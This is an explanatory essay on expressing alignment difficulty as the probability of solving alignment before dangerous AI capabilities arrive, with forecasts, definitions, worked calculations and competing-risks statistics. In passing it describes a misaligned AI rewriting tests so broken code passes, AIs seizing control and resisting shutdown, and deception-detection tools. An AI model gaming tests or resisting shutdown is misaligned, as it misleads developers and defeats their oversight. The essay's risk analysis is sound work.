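# Alignment difficulty measured as the chance of success before dangerous AI capabilities arrive

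## What it means to measure difficulty by a deadline

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers have no agreed measure of how hard the problem is. One common way to express the difficulty is as the probability that people solve alignment before AI systems become dangerously capable, called here the success probability, or S. People who expect alignment to be harder usually give a lower S. But S also depends on the size of the research effort and the speed of AI development, both of which can change while the technical problem stays the same.

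### The vocabulary

Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a program that fails its tests. An aligned system would repair the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. An engineer can catch this in a short program by reading the changes, but the check gets harder as the system becomes more capable. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots the bad moves of a novice, who would have great trouble spotting the grandmaster's.

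"Dangerous capabilities" means the level of AI ability at which a misaligned system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, the mistake is reversible because somebody can correct the filing. A system that could seize control of essential infrastructure and defeat every attempt to shut it down would have dangerous capabilities. Writers set the threshold at different levels.

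An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when dangerous capabilities might appear. One person's timeline might give a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2070. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If that takes ten years, researchers can study many generations of intermediate systems, but if it takes three months, they may get only one or two.

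A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and new evidence can change it even when the thing it is about stays the same. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, put a credence of 5–10% on catastrophic misalignment arising just from scaling up pre-trained models, which have only learned to predict text. By late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger had lowered this to 1–5% because substantial scaling had not produced such misalignment.

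The best-known estimate in this field is p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Definitions and time horizons vary. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at about 10%, a figure that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses as a reference point.

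### A bridge and a flood

S, then, is the probability that the solution comes before the danger. An everyday case shows how much goes into a number like that.

A town wants a bridge across its river before the flood season. The job takes 600 worker-days and the town has a crew of ten, so the crew needs sixty working days, or twelve weeks. In fourteen of the past twenty years, the river stayed low for at least twelve weeks from this date, so the town's engineer gives the bridge a 70% chance. Then the council hires five more workers. The job now takes eight weeks, and the river stayed low that long in nineteen of the twenty years, so the chance rises to 95%. If the council had instead sent half the original crew to mend roads, the job would have taken twenty-four weeks. The river has never stayed low that long, so the chance would have been close to zero.

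The engineer's percentage describes the task, the crew and the time available together, so it can jump even when the design of the bridge stays the same. It also depends on what the engineer knows. If nobody has drilled the river bed, the 600 worker-days are a guess, and a survey that finds solid rock will change the percentage even though the river, crew and weather are the same.

With alignment, the task is the required work, meaning the amount of useful research a solution needs regardless of the deadline. The research field is the crew. AI timelines take the place of the record of past floods, but they are a far worse guide because there are no past arrivals of dangerous capabilities to count. A more important difference is that the town does not cause its floods, while AI companies build the capabilities that set the deadline, and several of them also employ alignment researchers.

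McAleese gives an early worked example of the same reasoning. McAleese guessed that the chance of existential catastrophe would have been about 50% if superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) had arrived in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about fifty years. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, but they show how a moving deadline changes the risk. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had recently moved her median date for transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) from 2050 to 2040. By McAleese's estimates, the risk is about 22% if AI arrives in 2050 and about 32% if it arrives in 2040, so a reader who accepted Cotra's revision had to become more pessimistic without having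 learned anything about alignment.

The time available matters even to some of the most pessimistic writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect failure, but his case depends on people having neither a hundred years nor unlimited retries. He does not claim that any of these reasons would prevent success if people had both.

### Two measures without a calendar

Alignment researchers most often cite a difficulty scale charted by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. It runs from "trivial" through "steam engine" and "Apollo" to "P vs. NP" and "impossible", and people assign probabilities to the levels. (P vs. NP is the unsolved question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.) Readers commonly take the scale to measure total effort, so that in an Apollo world alignment would take about as much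 work as reaching the Moon.

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, proposed a more exact version in 2018, which measures the cost of safety as a share of the cost of developing the system. Alignment is easy on this measure if reliable safety costs 1–10% as much as development, medium at 10–100%, and hard above that. Dafoe also described a case that the percentages handle badly, in which safety would be manageable with two years of work on a finished system and almost impossible without them. The work might cost little in that case, and success would depend on whether anyone had time to do it.

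Effort scales are not enough to predict how things will turn out, because they leave out who will do the work, how fast, and by when. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) measures effort in person-years, judges alignment to be probably harder than making steam engines safe but easier than Apollo, and guesses that the field is 10–20% of the way there. Those estimates are fairly hopeful, but its separate answer to whether the work will be done in time, assuming 5–20 years, is "very likely not". Person-years are also hard to convert into dates, because if only a handful of people are able to work on a problem, it won't go faster when a government pays for a hundred thousand more.

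Two people can agree about how much effort alignment takes and still disagree about S. Hubinger writes that if alignment only means training away bad behaviour that developers can easily detect, then the world is at the trivial or steam-engine end of Olah's chart, and the field is up to the challenge. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* assumes the same low difficulty for the sake of argument and concludes that people probably die anyway, unless governments and developers start to take extinction risk more seriously. They disagree about the people who would do the work, and an effort scale can't show this because both sides would mark the same point on it.

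The other kind of measure is based on which technique would be enough. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks possible worlds by the weakest method that would align transformative AI. At level 1, almost nothing special is necessary. At level 2, it is enough to train the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Level 6 requires tools that inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the technology behind all current leading systems, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. A level on this scale is more useful to a researcher than "Apollo" because it suggests what to work on.

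But the levels only rank difficulty. The gap between two neighbouring levels may be small or enormous, and the author admits that a more powerful technique could be easier to develop than a weaker one lower on the scale. The levels also don't include dates. If the world is at level 6, S is high if the inspection tools mature two years before dangerous capabilities, but the result is a disaster if they mature ten years after. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, makes the technical side more precise by tying difficulty to the AI's architecture, the tasks it must perform to reduce risk, and the feedback it needs in training. It treats the question of whether anyone uses aligned systems to reduce risk effectively as a separate "deployment problem".

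### Why people use the deadline anyway

S is attractive as a measure because it bears directly on whether things go well. A solution that arrives a year after an irreversible catastrophe is worth nothing, however little work it took. S also makes it possible to compare very different policies. Hiring more researchers and slowing down AI development look unrelated on an effort scale, because hiring adds to the work done and slowing down does not. But both can raise S, so one can at least ask which raises it more.

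Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons this way about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5–10 years, but thinks that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The early date for the danger is about three years before the early date for the tool, so he concludes that "We are thus in a race between interpretability and model intelligence." He proposes more research to develop the tool sooner. He also proposes export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and they could use part of that lead to wait for interpretability to improve.

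By September 2026, the emphasis had moved to the deadline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause in 2023 would have helped much less, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them and asking the US government to support work on an "option to buy time".

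Critics of these plans often accept the framing but dispute the quantities. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. A deeper objection is that the framing assumes success and the arrival of dangerous capabilities each happen at a distinct moment. Amodei himself says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance helps somewhat. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and predicts that there will be neither a distinct moment when human-level AI arrives nor a single insight that makes AI safe. If that is right, "before" is less precise than the definition of S suggests, and any figure for S depends on where its author sets the thresholds for success and for dangerous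 capabilities.

Forecasters have nonetheless estimated a quantity similar to S. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether anyone would solve the control problem before the creation of "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an early and modest form of human-level AI. In September 2024 the forecast was 1%. As Metaculus explains in *AI safety and timelines*, the control problem is broader than alignment because it also covers methods such as restricting what an AI can do. The forecasters were therefore pessimistic even though the question allowed more ways to succeed than alignment alone.

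Subtracting S from one does not give p(doom). A second question on the same site, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), had a forecast of 2% in October 2025. Taken at face value, this forecast and the 1% together imply that humanity will almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time but will almost certainly survive. Both forecasts could be consistent, because weak AGI may come well before dangerous capabilities, an unsolved problem need not kill everyone within five years, and the forecasts are a year apart.

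S is also hard to treat as a measurement because it depends on what people choose to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates several of those choices: progress on safety itself, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint in building more capable systems. S combines them into one figure, so it is unclear whether S describes the alignment problem or the people who are working on it and setting its deadline. Any p(doom) that relies on S has the same problem, since it is unclear how much of the estimate is a finding about AI and how much is a guess about what people will decide to do. Ord's 10% already assumes that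 humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk, and McAleese thinks the figure would be far higher without one.

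## What counts as solved, and what counts as dangerous

Two forecasters with identical beliefs about AI can give very different values of S if they define "solved" or "dangerous" differently. One might count alignment as solved when most experts are satisfied, while the other requires a near-zero risk of catastrophe. Or one might set the deadline at human-level AI and the other at superintelligence.

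### Standards for "solved"

The easiest standard to check is whether somebody announces a solution. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) is a Metaculus question about superintelligence alignment with a deadline of June 30, 2027. The forecast was 1% in both September 2025 and June 2026. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, requires OpenAI to claim that if it started building a superintelligence right then, using only its existing methods, the result would be safe. Traders put the chance of such a statement before 2030 at 21%. Either statement would be weak evidence about alignment, since OpenAI has products to sell.

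Asking outside experts reduces that conflict of interest. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) collects forecasts of the share who will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. In July 2025 the median forecast was 31%, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 51.5%, which implies a slightly higher chance of a majority. The median rose to 41% in September 2025 and had fallen to 20% by June 2026. Only about 35 people had made forecasts by September 2025, so a few of them could have moved the median a long way.

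*Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, another Manifold market, has a stricter requirement. At least 90% of leading AI developers must have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe, and the market's creator intends to judge this mainly by asking three leading AIs. Traders put the chance at 35%. But the market is judged a year after AGI arrives, so an agreement could count even if it came too late for S.

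Experts can also agree and be wrong, which is a reason to define success by the remaining risk. McAleese suggests treating alignment as solved when the total risk from the transition to superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. How much the exact threshold matters depends on how the risk falls over time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, it reaches 1 in 100 after 49 years and 1 in 1,000 less than a year later. If each decade of research halves the remaining risk instead, reaching 1 in 100 takes about 56 years and 1 in 1,000 about 90.

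The transition happens only once, so nobody could confirm a risk of 1 in 1,000 by counting outcomes. The figure has to be somebody's credence, and S is therefore the probability that this credence will be low enough by the deadline.

In the first essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have met three conditions. First, they have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs that pursue power against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Second, they have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. A society that could cure cancer with AI but chooses not to would still meet this condition. Third, they have built superintelligent agents and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

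This definition is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't require methods that will work on ever more powerful systems, or safety measures that let a careful developer keep up with a reckless one. It doesn't even guarantee that people keep control for the next few decades. Carlsmith accepts these limits because anyone who has solved the problem in this sense has safe, superintelligent help with the problems that remain.

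Carlsmith also describes two ways to prevent a loss of control without solving alignment. People "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handle" it if they build them and keep control but can't safely use the agents' main abilities.

The definition can't go directly into S, however. It requires people to have built superintelligent agents already, so nobody can meet it before superintelligence arrives. If "dangerous capabilities" means superintelligence, S would be zero by definition. To and combine Carlsmith's standard with a deadline, success has to mean that people are able to build such agents safely, even though nobody has built one yet.

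### Thresholds for "dangerous"

The lowest threshold in common use is weak AGI, which Metaculus defines as a single system that passes four tests. The hardest is probably a text-based Turing test, in which the machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Passing doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, but *AI safety and timelines*, the essay on Metaculus, argues that human-level AIs could be a threat because they could be copied in huge numbers or run at higher speed. The essay rejects the comparison with harmful humans, whom police and courts already deal with, because such AIs would be far more alien than any criminal and would multiply much faster.

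A second candidate is AI that can automate AI research. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, expects AGI to do this and rapidly improve itself into superintelligence. On that view, people need the solution before AI research is automated, even if the first automated researchers couldn't overpower anyone. But that deadline excludes any alignment work those researchers might do, which Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, regards as one of the main routes to a solution.

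Colbourn also thinks people should plan for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing, rather than the median date. In January 2026, Colbourn put that date within the same year. Planning for the earlier date is a reasonable precaution for a treaty that has to be ready on time. S doesn't need a single date, because it averages over the whole timeline.

The highest threshold is superintelligence, and definitions of it also differ. In the 2022 Metaculus forecasts, a system qualified if it could do any task as well as the best human of 2021. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, which could arrive years later.

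The time available for alignment research depends heavily on which capabilities count as dangerous. In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for "general AI", a more demanding milestone. Counting from the end of 2026, researchers would have about eight months before the first date and almost four years before the second.

The same list put superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, or around January 2030. That is ten months before its date for general AI, which should be the easier milestone. The dates needn't be consistent, because different groups of people answered the questions and adding a median gap to a median date doesn't give a true median. But the mismatch shows the risk of taking "solved" from one forecast and "dangerous" from another.

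The thresholds don't move together either. In October 2025, the median in Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was 17 October 2027, only six weeks later than the 2026 figure. Over roughly the same period, the date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. The changed timelines were therefore a good reason to lower S if the deadline was set at general AI, but almost no reason if it was set at weak AGI.

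### The Metaculus forecast and its fall

The Metaculus forecast that people will solve the control problem before AGI fell from 10% in April 2022 to 1% in autumn 2024. The 2022 essay links its figure to question 6509 and uses the phrase "the first AGI". The 1% appears without a question number on the page for another question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, and refers to "weak" AGI. Both figures very probably belong to question 6509, because the essay defines AGI by the same four-part test that Metaculus now uses for weakly general AI.

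Some of this drop may reflect a nearer deadline rather than alignment turning out to be harder than people thought. In April 2022, forecasters expected the first AGI in 2037, fifteen years away. By the autumn of 2024, they expected weak AGI in April 2028, about three and a half years away.

If the chance of a solution is the same every year, the shorter deadline alone would account for most of the drop. A 10% chance over fifteen years is about 0.7% a year, which gives roughly 2.4% over three and a half years. The shorter deadline could account for all of the drop if a solution needs many years of groundwork, because the chance of success in the first few years would then be almost zero. Otherwise, growing pessimism about the research or a change in who was forecasting might explain the rest. The two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Forecasts for a fixed calendar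 date would help, because their deadline doesn't shift with AI timelines. The question about OpenAI has such a date, but it covers only one company's announcement.

According to the essay, the answer is No if people solve the control problem after AGI but before superintelligence, and this rule became more important over time. In 2022 it hardly mattered, because forecasters expected superintelligence about six months after AGI. By November 2024, the expected gap in casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* had grown to 42 months, while weak AGI was only about 35 months away. The rule therefore excluded more than half of the time forecasters expected before superintelligence. Someone could have agreed with the 1% and still thought a solution before superintelligence fairly likely.

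### Known in time and used in time

Even a solution that arrives in time may not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes six months and a rival is three months behind. The developer might skip the work for fear of being overtaken, or because its chief executive wants the power that comes with being first. The superintelligence would be misaligned even though alignment was easy and the developer knew how to do it. People who worry about this point out that no leading AI company has credibly shown that it would wait. Carlsmith acknowledges that a developer who can build a system safely can still choose an unsafe way.

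"Known in time" means that a working method exists before dangerous capabilities arrive. "Used in time" means that every developer able to cause a catastrophe also applies it. If there is a 60% chance that the method is known in time and a 90% chance that the only relevant developer then uses it, the chance of use in time is 54%. If there are five relevant developers, each independently 90% likely to use it, the chance that all five do is 59%, and the chance of use in time falls to 35%.

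Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption. Carlsmith argues that nearly every developer has its own reasons to avoid losing control of its AI, so a cautious developer can win over a reckless one by sharing safety methods and better evidence of the danger. Much depends on the "alignment tax", the extra time and money that safety requires. Few companies would risk a catastrophe to save a week, but they would be much more tempted to do so to save two years. A harder alignment problem can therefore both delay the solution and make developers less willing to use it.

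The standards for "solved" also differ on whether a solution must be used or only known. A truthful statement from OpenAI that its methods would work establishes only that they are known. McAleese's threshold covers the total risk from the transition, so a world where developers are likely to ignore a good method wouldn't meet it. Someone choosing between technical research projects mostly needs the chance that a solution is known in time, while someone estimating the risk of catastrophe also needs the chance that developers use it. S here means that a solution is known in time, and the chance that developers use it is a separate number.

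### A capability frontier and a safety range

Carlsmith compares two quantities that change over time. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range at every step, whereas a single deadline suggests that safety has to be achieved only once.

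Safety research extends the range. Tests and forecasts help the developer judge where the range ends and whether the next system would fall outside it. Restraint keeps the developer from building that system until the range covers it. In Carlsmith's analogy, explorers in a dark cave have to get past patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. They have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, but only a weak flashlight to find it with. Even with an excellent lamp, they can still be poisoned if they miss a patch or walk on before the slime has melted.

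A single S, defined at one level of AI capability, can miss a failure at a lower level. Suppose capability runs from 1 to 10, with superintelligence at 10. A company has reached level 4 and knows how to make systems safe up to level 5. Its safety research raises that limit by one level every two years. If the company also builds one level higher every two years, it stays safe all the way to level 10, although for most of that time nobody knows how to make level 10 safe. If it builds one level higher every year, it reaches level 7 in year three, when the safe limit is only 6.5. An S defined at level 10 would record a failure in year six, when the company reaches that level four years ahead of its safety research. But the company was already above the safe limit three years earlier, and if level 7 was enough for a catastrophe, the deadline at level 10 was too late.

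Small risks also add up over many steps. In Carlsmith's model, "safe" can mean any chosen probability of failure. Ten steps that each carry a 1-in-100 risk of disaster have a combined risk of nearly 10%, and at 1 in 1,000 per step the combined risk is about 1%. Meeting McAleese's threshold for the whole transition would require a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 at each step.

These calculations treat the steps as independent, but they may not be. Safe systems at one level could help researchers make the next level safe, so an early success would improve the later odds. Methods that worked on one model could also fail on a stronger one in ways that a little more work would fix, if the developer can do that work before losing control. S at a single threshold is still a useful summary, but it doesn't show at which level trouble is likely or how much a delay there would help.

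### If dangerous capabilities never arrive

S is also ambiguous in worlds where dangerous capabilities never arrive, perhaps because of a lasting treaty or an unexpected technical barrier. Such worlds have no deadline, so we need a convention for what counts as "solved before the deadline".

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous capabilities won't arrive this century. The forecaster gives researchers a 30% chance of solving alignment first if the capabilities do arrive, and a 50% chance of solving it if they don't. Now suppose a treaty raises the chance of no arrival to 60% and changes nothing else.

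| How to treat worlds where dangerous capabilities never arrive | S before the treaty | S after the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30% | 30% |
| Count them all as successes | 44% | 72% |
| Count them as successes only if researchers solve alignment anyway | 34% | 42% |
| Count them all as failures | 24% | 12% |

The treaty halves the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive at all, from 80% to 40%. S rises, stays the same or falls depending on the convention.

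Existing forecasts and definitions also differ in how they treat worlds without advanced AI. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* becomes void if there is no AGI by 2050, so it excludes those worlds. A Metaculus question about whether the transition to superintelligence will go well does the same, with a cut-off of 2300. Carlsmith says people who never build superintelligent agents have avoided the alignment problem, and he counts that as not failing.

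The clearest convention is to leave these worlds out of S and report the chance of arrival next to it as a separate number. S is then the probability that a solution is known in time, given that dangerous capabilities arrive by a stated cut-off date. The treaty in the example changes the chance of arrival but leaves S at 30%, because it did nothing for the research. A 2050 cut-off will usually give a lower S than a 2300 cut-off, because it excludes the worlds in which dangerous capabilities arrive later and researchers have the most time.

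## How required work, effort and arrival time combine into one probability

To calculate S, a forecaster needs a probability distribution over the work D that is still required, an estimate of the work W(t) that researchers will do over the next t years, and an AI timeline.

### From words to a formula

Suppose dangerous capabilities arrive in exactly ten years, and researchers will have done 10,000 researcher-years of useful work by then. (A researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year.) They succeed if the problem needs no more work than that, so their chance of success is the probability that D, the required work, is at most 10,000 researcher-years. The forecaster repeats the calculation for every other possible arrival time, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that arrival time.

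If there are only a few possible arrival times, the average is a sum:

S = Σ P(D ≤ W(t) | T = t) × P(T = t)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(D ≤ W(t) | T = t) is therefore the probability that the work done by time t is enough, given that dangerous capabilities arrive at time t. Most timelines spread over a continuous range of dates, and the sum then becomes an integral:

S = ∫ P(D ≤ W(t) | T = t) f(t) dt

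Here f(t) is the forecaster's probability density for the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. S includes only worlds where they arrive before the cut-off date, so f(t) covers only dates up to the cut-off and integrates to 1 over them.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks the remaining work is equally likely to be 4,500, 18,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, and that dangerous capabilities are equally likely to arrive in 4, 10 or 25 years. The amount of work and the arrival time are independent, so learning one would not change the forecaster's probabilities for the other. Researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of useful work each year.

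The numbers are invented, but their scale is not far from a published estimate. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that the work done so far took between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. If 10,000 is 10–20% of the total, which is the essay's guess, 40,000–90,000 person-years remain. For comparison, it estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years and that reaching the Moon took more than three million.

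The forecaster's beliefs give nine equally likely combinations:

| Arrival time | Work done by then | D = 4,500 | D = 18,000 | D = 100,000 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4,000 | Failure | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| 10 years | 10,000 | Success | Failure | Failure | 1/3 |
| 25 years | 25,000 | Success | Success | Failure | 2/3 |

Researchers succeed in three of the nine combinations, so S is 1/3.

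If the amount of useful work done each year doubles, the totals for the three arrival times rise to 8,000, 20,000 and 50,000, the chances of success become 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and S rises to 5/9. (Doubling the work would probably take more than twice as many researchers, since each additional one tends to contribute less than the one before.) If useful work stays at 1,000 a year and every arrival time halves instead, the totals fall to 2,000, 5,000 and 12,500, the chances of success become 0, 1/3 and 1/3, and S falls to 2/9. S therefore ranges from 22% to 56% with no change in the forecaster's beliefs about D.

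Timelines do change quickly. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reaching it would bring dangerous capabilities closer, though an Automated Coder isn't necessarily dangerous itself. The forecast changed partly because of a newer version of a dataset on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Like Ajeya Cotra's revision of her timeline, such a change lowers S even when there is no new information about alignment.

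The spread of a timeline matters as well as its median. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasts had hardly changed, but the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them. Suppose someone is sure that D is 18,000. With the example's timeline, this person's S is 1/3, because researchers succeed only if they have 25 years. If the person then becomes certain that dangerous capabilities will arrive in ten years, the median stays at ten years but S falls to zero.

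### What an early arrival implies about the problem

The example used the same three values of D for every arrival time. That is correct only if D and T are independent, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

If dangerous capabilities arrive in four years, the systems will probably resemble current ones, and much of the existing research will apply to them. Over twenty-five years, developers could switch to a different technology, making some of that research useless. McAleese argues that alignment work becomes more relevant as arrival approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that what researchers can test is limited until AGI exists, because nobody knows its exact algorithms and architecture before then. Both arguments suggest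 that D is smaller when dangerous capabilities arrive early.

But an early arrival could also suggest that D is larger. Somebody might discover an unexpected shortcut, leaving researchers with a powerful system unlike anything they have studied. To condition on T = t, the forecaster has to work out which kinds of AI could plausibly arrive at each date and how hard they would be to align.

The relationship between D and T can change S a great deal. Suppose the forecaster still gives each amount of work and each arrival time a one-in-three chance, but now believes that the required work will be 4,500 if dangerous capabilities arrive in 4 years, 18,000 if they arrive in 10 years, and 100,000 if they arrive in 25 years. Researchers fall short in all three cases, so S is zero. If the forecaster instead pairs 4 years with 100,000, 10 years with 4,500, and 25 years with 18,000, researchers succeed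 in two of the three cases and S is 2/3. No pairing gives a higher figure, because 4 years is too short for even the smallest amount of work. The separate distributions of D and T therefore only narrow S to between 0 and 2/3.

S is zero when an early arrival goes with an easier problem partly because of the numbers chosen. If the easiest version needed 4,000 researcher-years instead of 4,500, researchers would finish it just in time, and S would be 1/3 with the same pairing.

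*Safety timelines*, an early attempt by Apart Research to calculate S, assumed that the date alignment is solved is independent of the date AGI arrives. It describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their AGI timelines, then tried to do the same for solving alignment, which very few of them had ever thought about. The few who gave a date settled on 2037, fifteen years away at the time. Apart drew random dates from a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared them with random dates from the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI. Alignment was solved first in 58.73% of the draws.

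A commenter objected that the two dates were very unlikely to be independent. Apart agreed that they could affect each other in many ways but said the calculation was only an illustration. Another problem is that the bell curve implies a 7% chance that researchers had already solved alignment by 2022. Apart's figure is also far above the 10% that Metaculus forecasters gave in April 2022, probably mostly because of the date on the whiteboard.

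### Different problems with the same S

Reporting only S loses information, even when a forecaster handles the relationship between D and T correctly. An easy problem with little time can have the same S as a hard problem with plenty of time.

Suppose researchers do a steady amount of useful work r each year, so that they have done rT by the time dangerous capabilities arrive. They succeed if D ≤ rT. Dividing both sides by rT gives the same condition as a ratio:

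D / (rT) ≤ 1

S is the probability that the ratio D / (rT) is at most 1. Multiplying every possible D and every possible T by the same positive number c changes the ratio to cD / (rcT), and c cancels. Each combination has the same outcome as before, so S doesn't change. The proof doesn't need D and T to be independent, because c cancels within each combination before the forecaster averages over them.

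In the worked example, halving the required work and the arrival times gives problems of 2,250, 9,000 and 50,000 researcher-years and arrival times of 2, 5 and 12.5 years. Researchers will have done 2,000, 5,000 or 12,500 researcher-years of work by then, so their chances of success are still 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and S is still 1/3. Likewise, S stays the same if a problem requires ten times as much work and researchers do ten times as much each year.

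The difference matters when people choose a policy. Suppose governments could delay dangerous capabilities by five years without changing anything else. In the original example, the arrival times become 9, 15 and 30 years, and S rises from 1/3 to 4/9. In the halved version, they become 7, 10 and 17.5 years, and S rises from 1/3 to 5/9. The delay raises S twice as much in the halved version because five extra years help more when time is short and the problem is easier. Doubling the research effort would raise S to 5/9 in both. Two advisers who both report an S of 1/3 could therefore agree on the value of hiring researchers but disagree on the value of a delay, and no one could tell why from S alone.

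The cancellation is exact only if effort is steady. In a growing field, researchers do most of their work in the later years, so halving the time removes more than half of the work, and D would have to shrink by more than half to keep S the same. But the ambiguity remains however fast the field grows. Each possible D corresponds to a finish date, and S is the probability that this date comes no later than the arrival date. Halving the time to both dates doesn't change their order, so S stays the same.

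### What a record of outcomes would leave unknown

Suppose an observer watches 900 civilisations that face exactly the odds in the worked example, and records which event comes first in each one and when. Suppose also that alignment research ends when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Researchers finish first in 300 civilisations, 200 of them after four and a half years and 100 after eighteen. Dangerous capabilities arrive first in the other 600: 300 in year 4, 200 in year 10 and 100 in year 25. The observer now knows S is 1/3. But nobody can tell how close the researchers were in the 300 civilisations where dangerous capabilities arrived in year 4. They might have been six months from a solution or ninety-six years from one. The record would be the same whether none of those 300 had the easiest problem, making it the problem in only 200 of the 900 civilisations, or all of them did, making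 it the problem in 500.

In medicine, statisticians call this difficulty the problem of competing risks. If a patient dies of a heart attack at 60, no one can observe when cancer would have killed them. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers an animal exposed to several causes of death. For each cause, the animal has a "potential survival time", the age at which it would die if that were the only cause. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and which cause it belongs to, but they usually want to know something else, such as how long the animals would live if one disease disappeared.

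Tsiatis proved that even perfect data of this kind can't show how the potential survival times are related. The proof takes the observed rate at which surviving animals die of each cause at each age, then constructs an imaginary population in which the causes are independent and each kills at that rate. This population produces the same ages and causes of death as the real one, whatever the true relationship between the causes. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore always find a perfect fit, so the fit is no evidence that the assumption is right.

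The resulting errors can be large. In one version of Tsiatis's example, animals that would take longer to die from one disease tend to die sooner from the other. If only the first disease existed, 37% of the animals would live to age 10. An analyst with perfect records who assumed the two times of death were independent would calculate 14%.

For alignment, the two competing events are the solution and the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The match isn't perfect, since people who solve alignment first can still find out when dangerous capabilities arrive. But S contains much less information than the data in Tsiatis's theorem, because it is only the final share of cases in which the solution came first, without the dates. If those data can't identify the joint distribution of D and T, S can't either.

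Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom point out in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) that the joint distribution can remain unknown even when researchers know the full distribution of each event time. Without assumptions about how the two times are related, the data only put limits on each distribution, and *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) describes the worst-case limits as wide.

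Statisticians can infer more by adding information or assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which other data on each case, such as a patient's age, make the distributions identifiable for two common families of models. Statisticians can also assume a particular mathematical form for the dependence between the events. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) develops an approach for cases where researchers know neither the distributions nor the form of the dependence.

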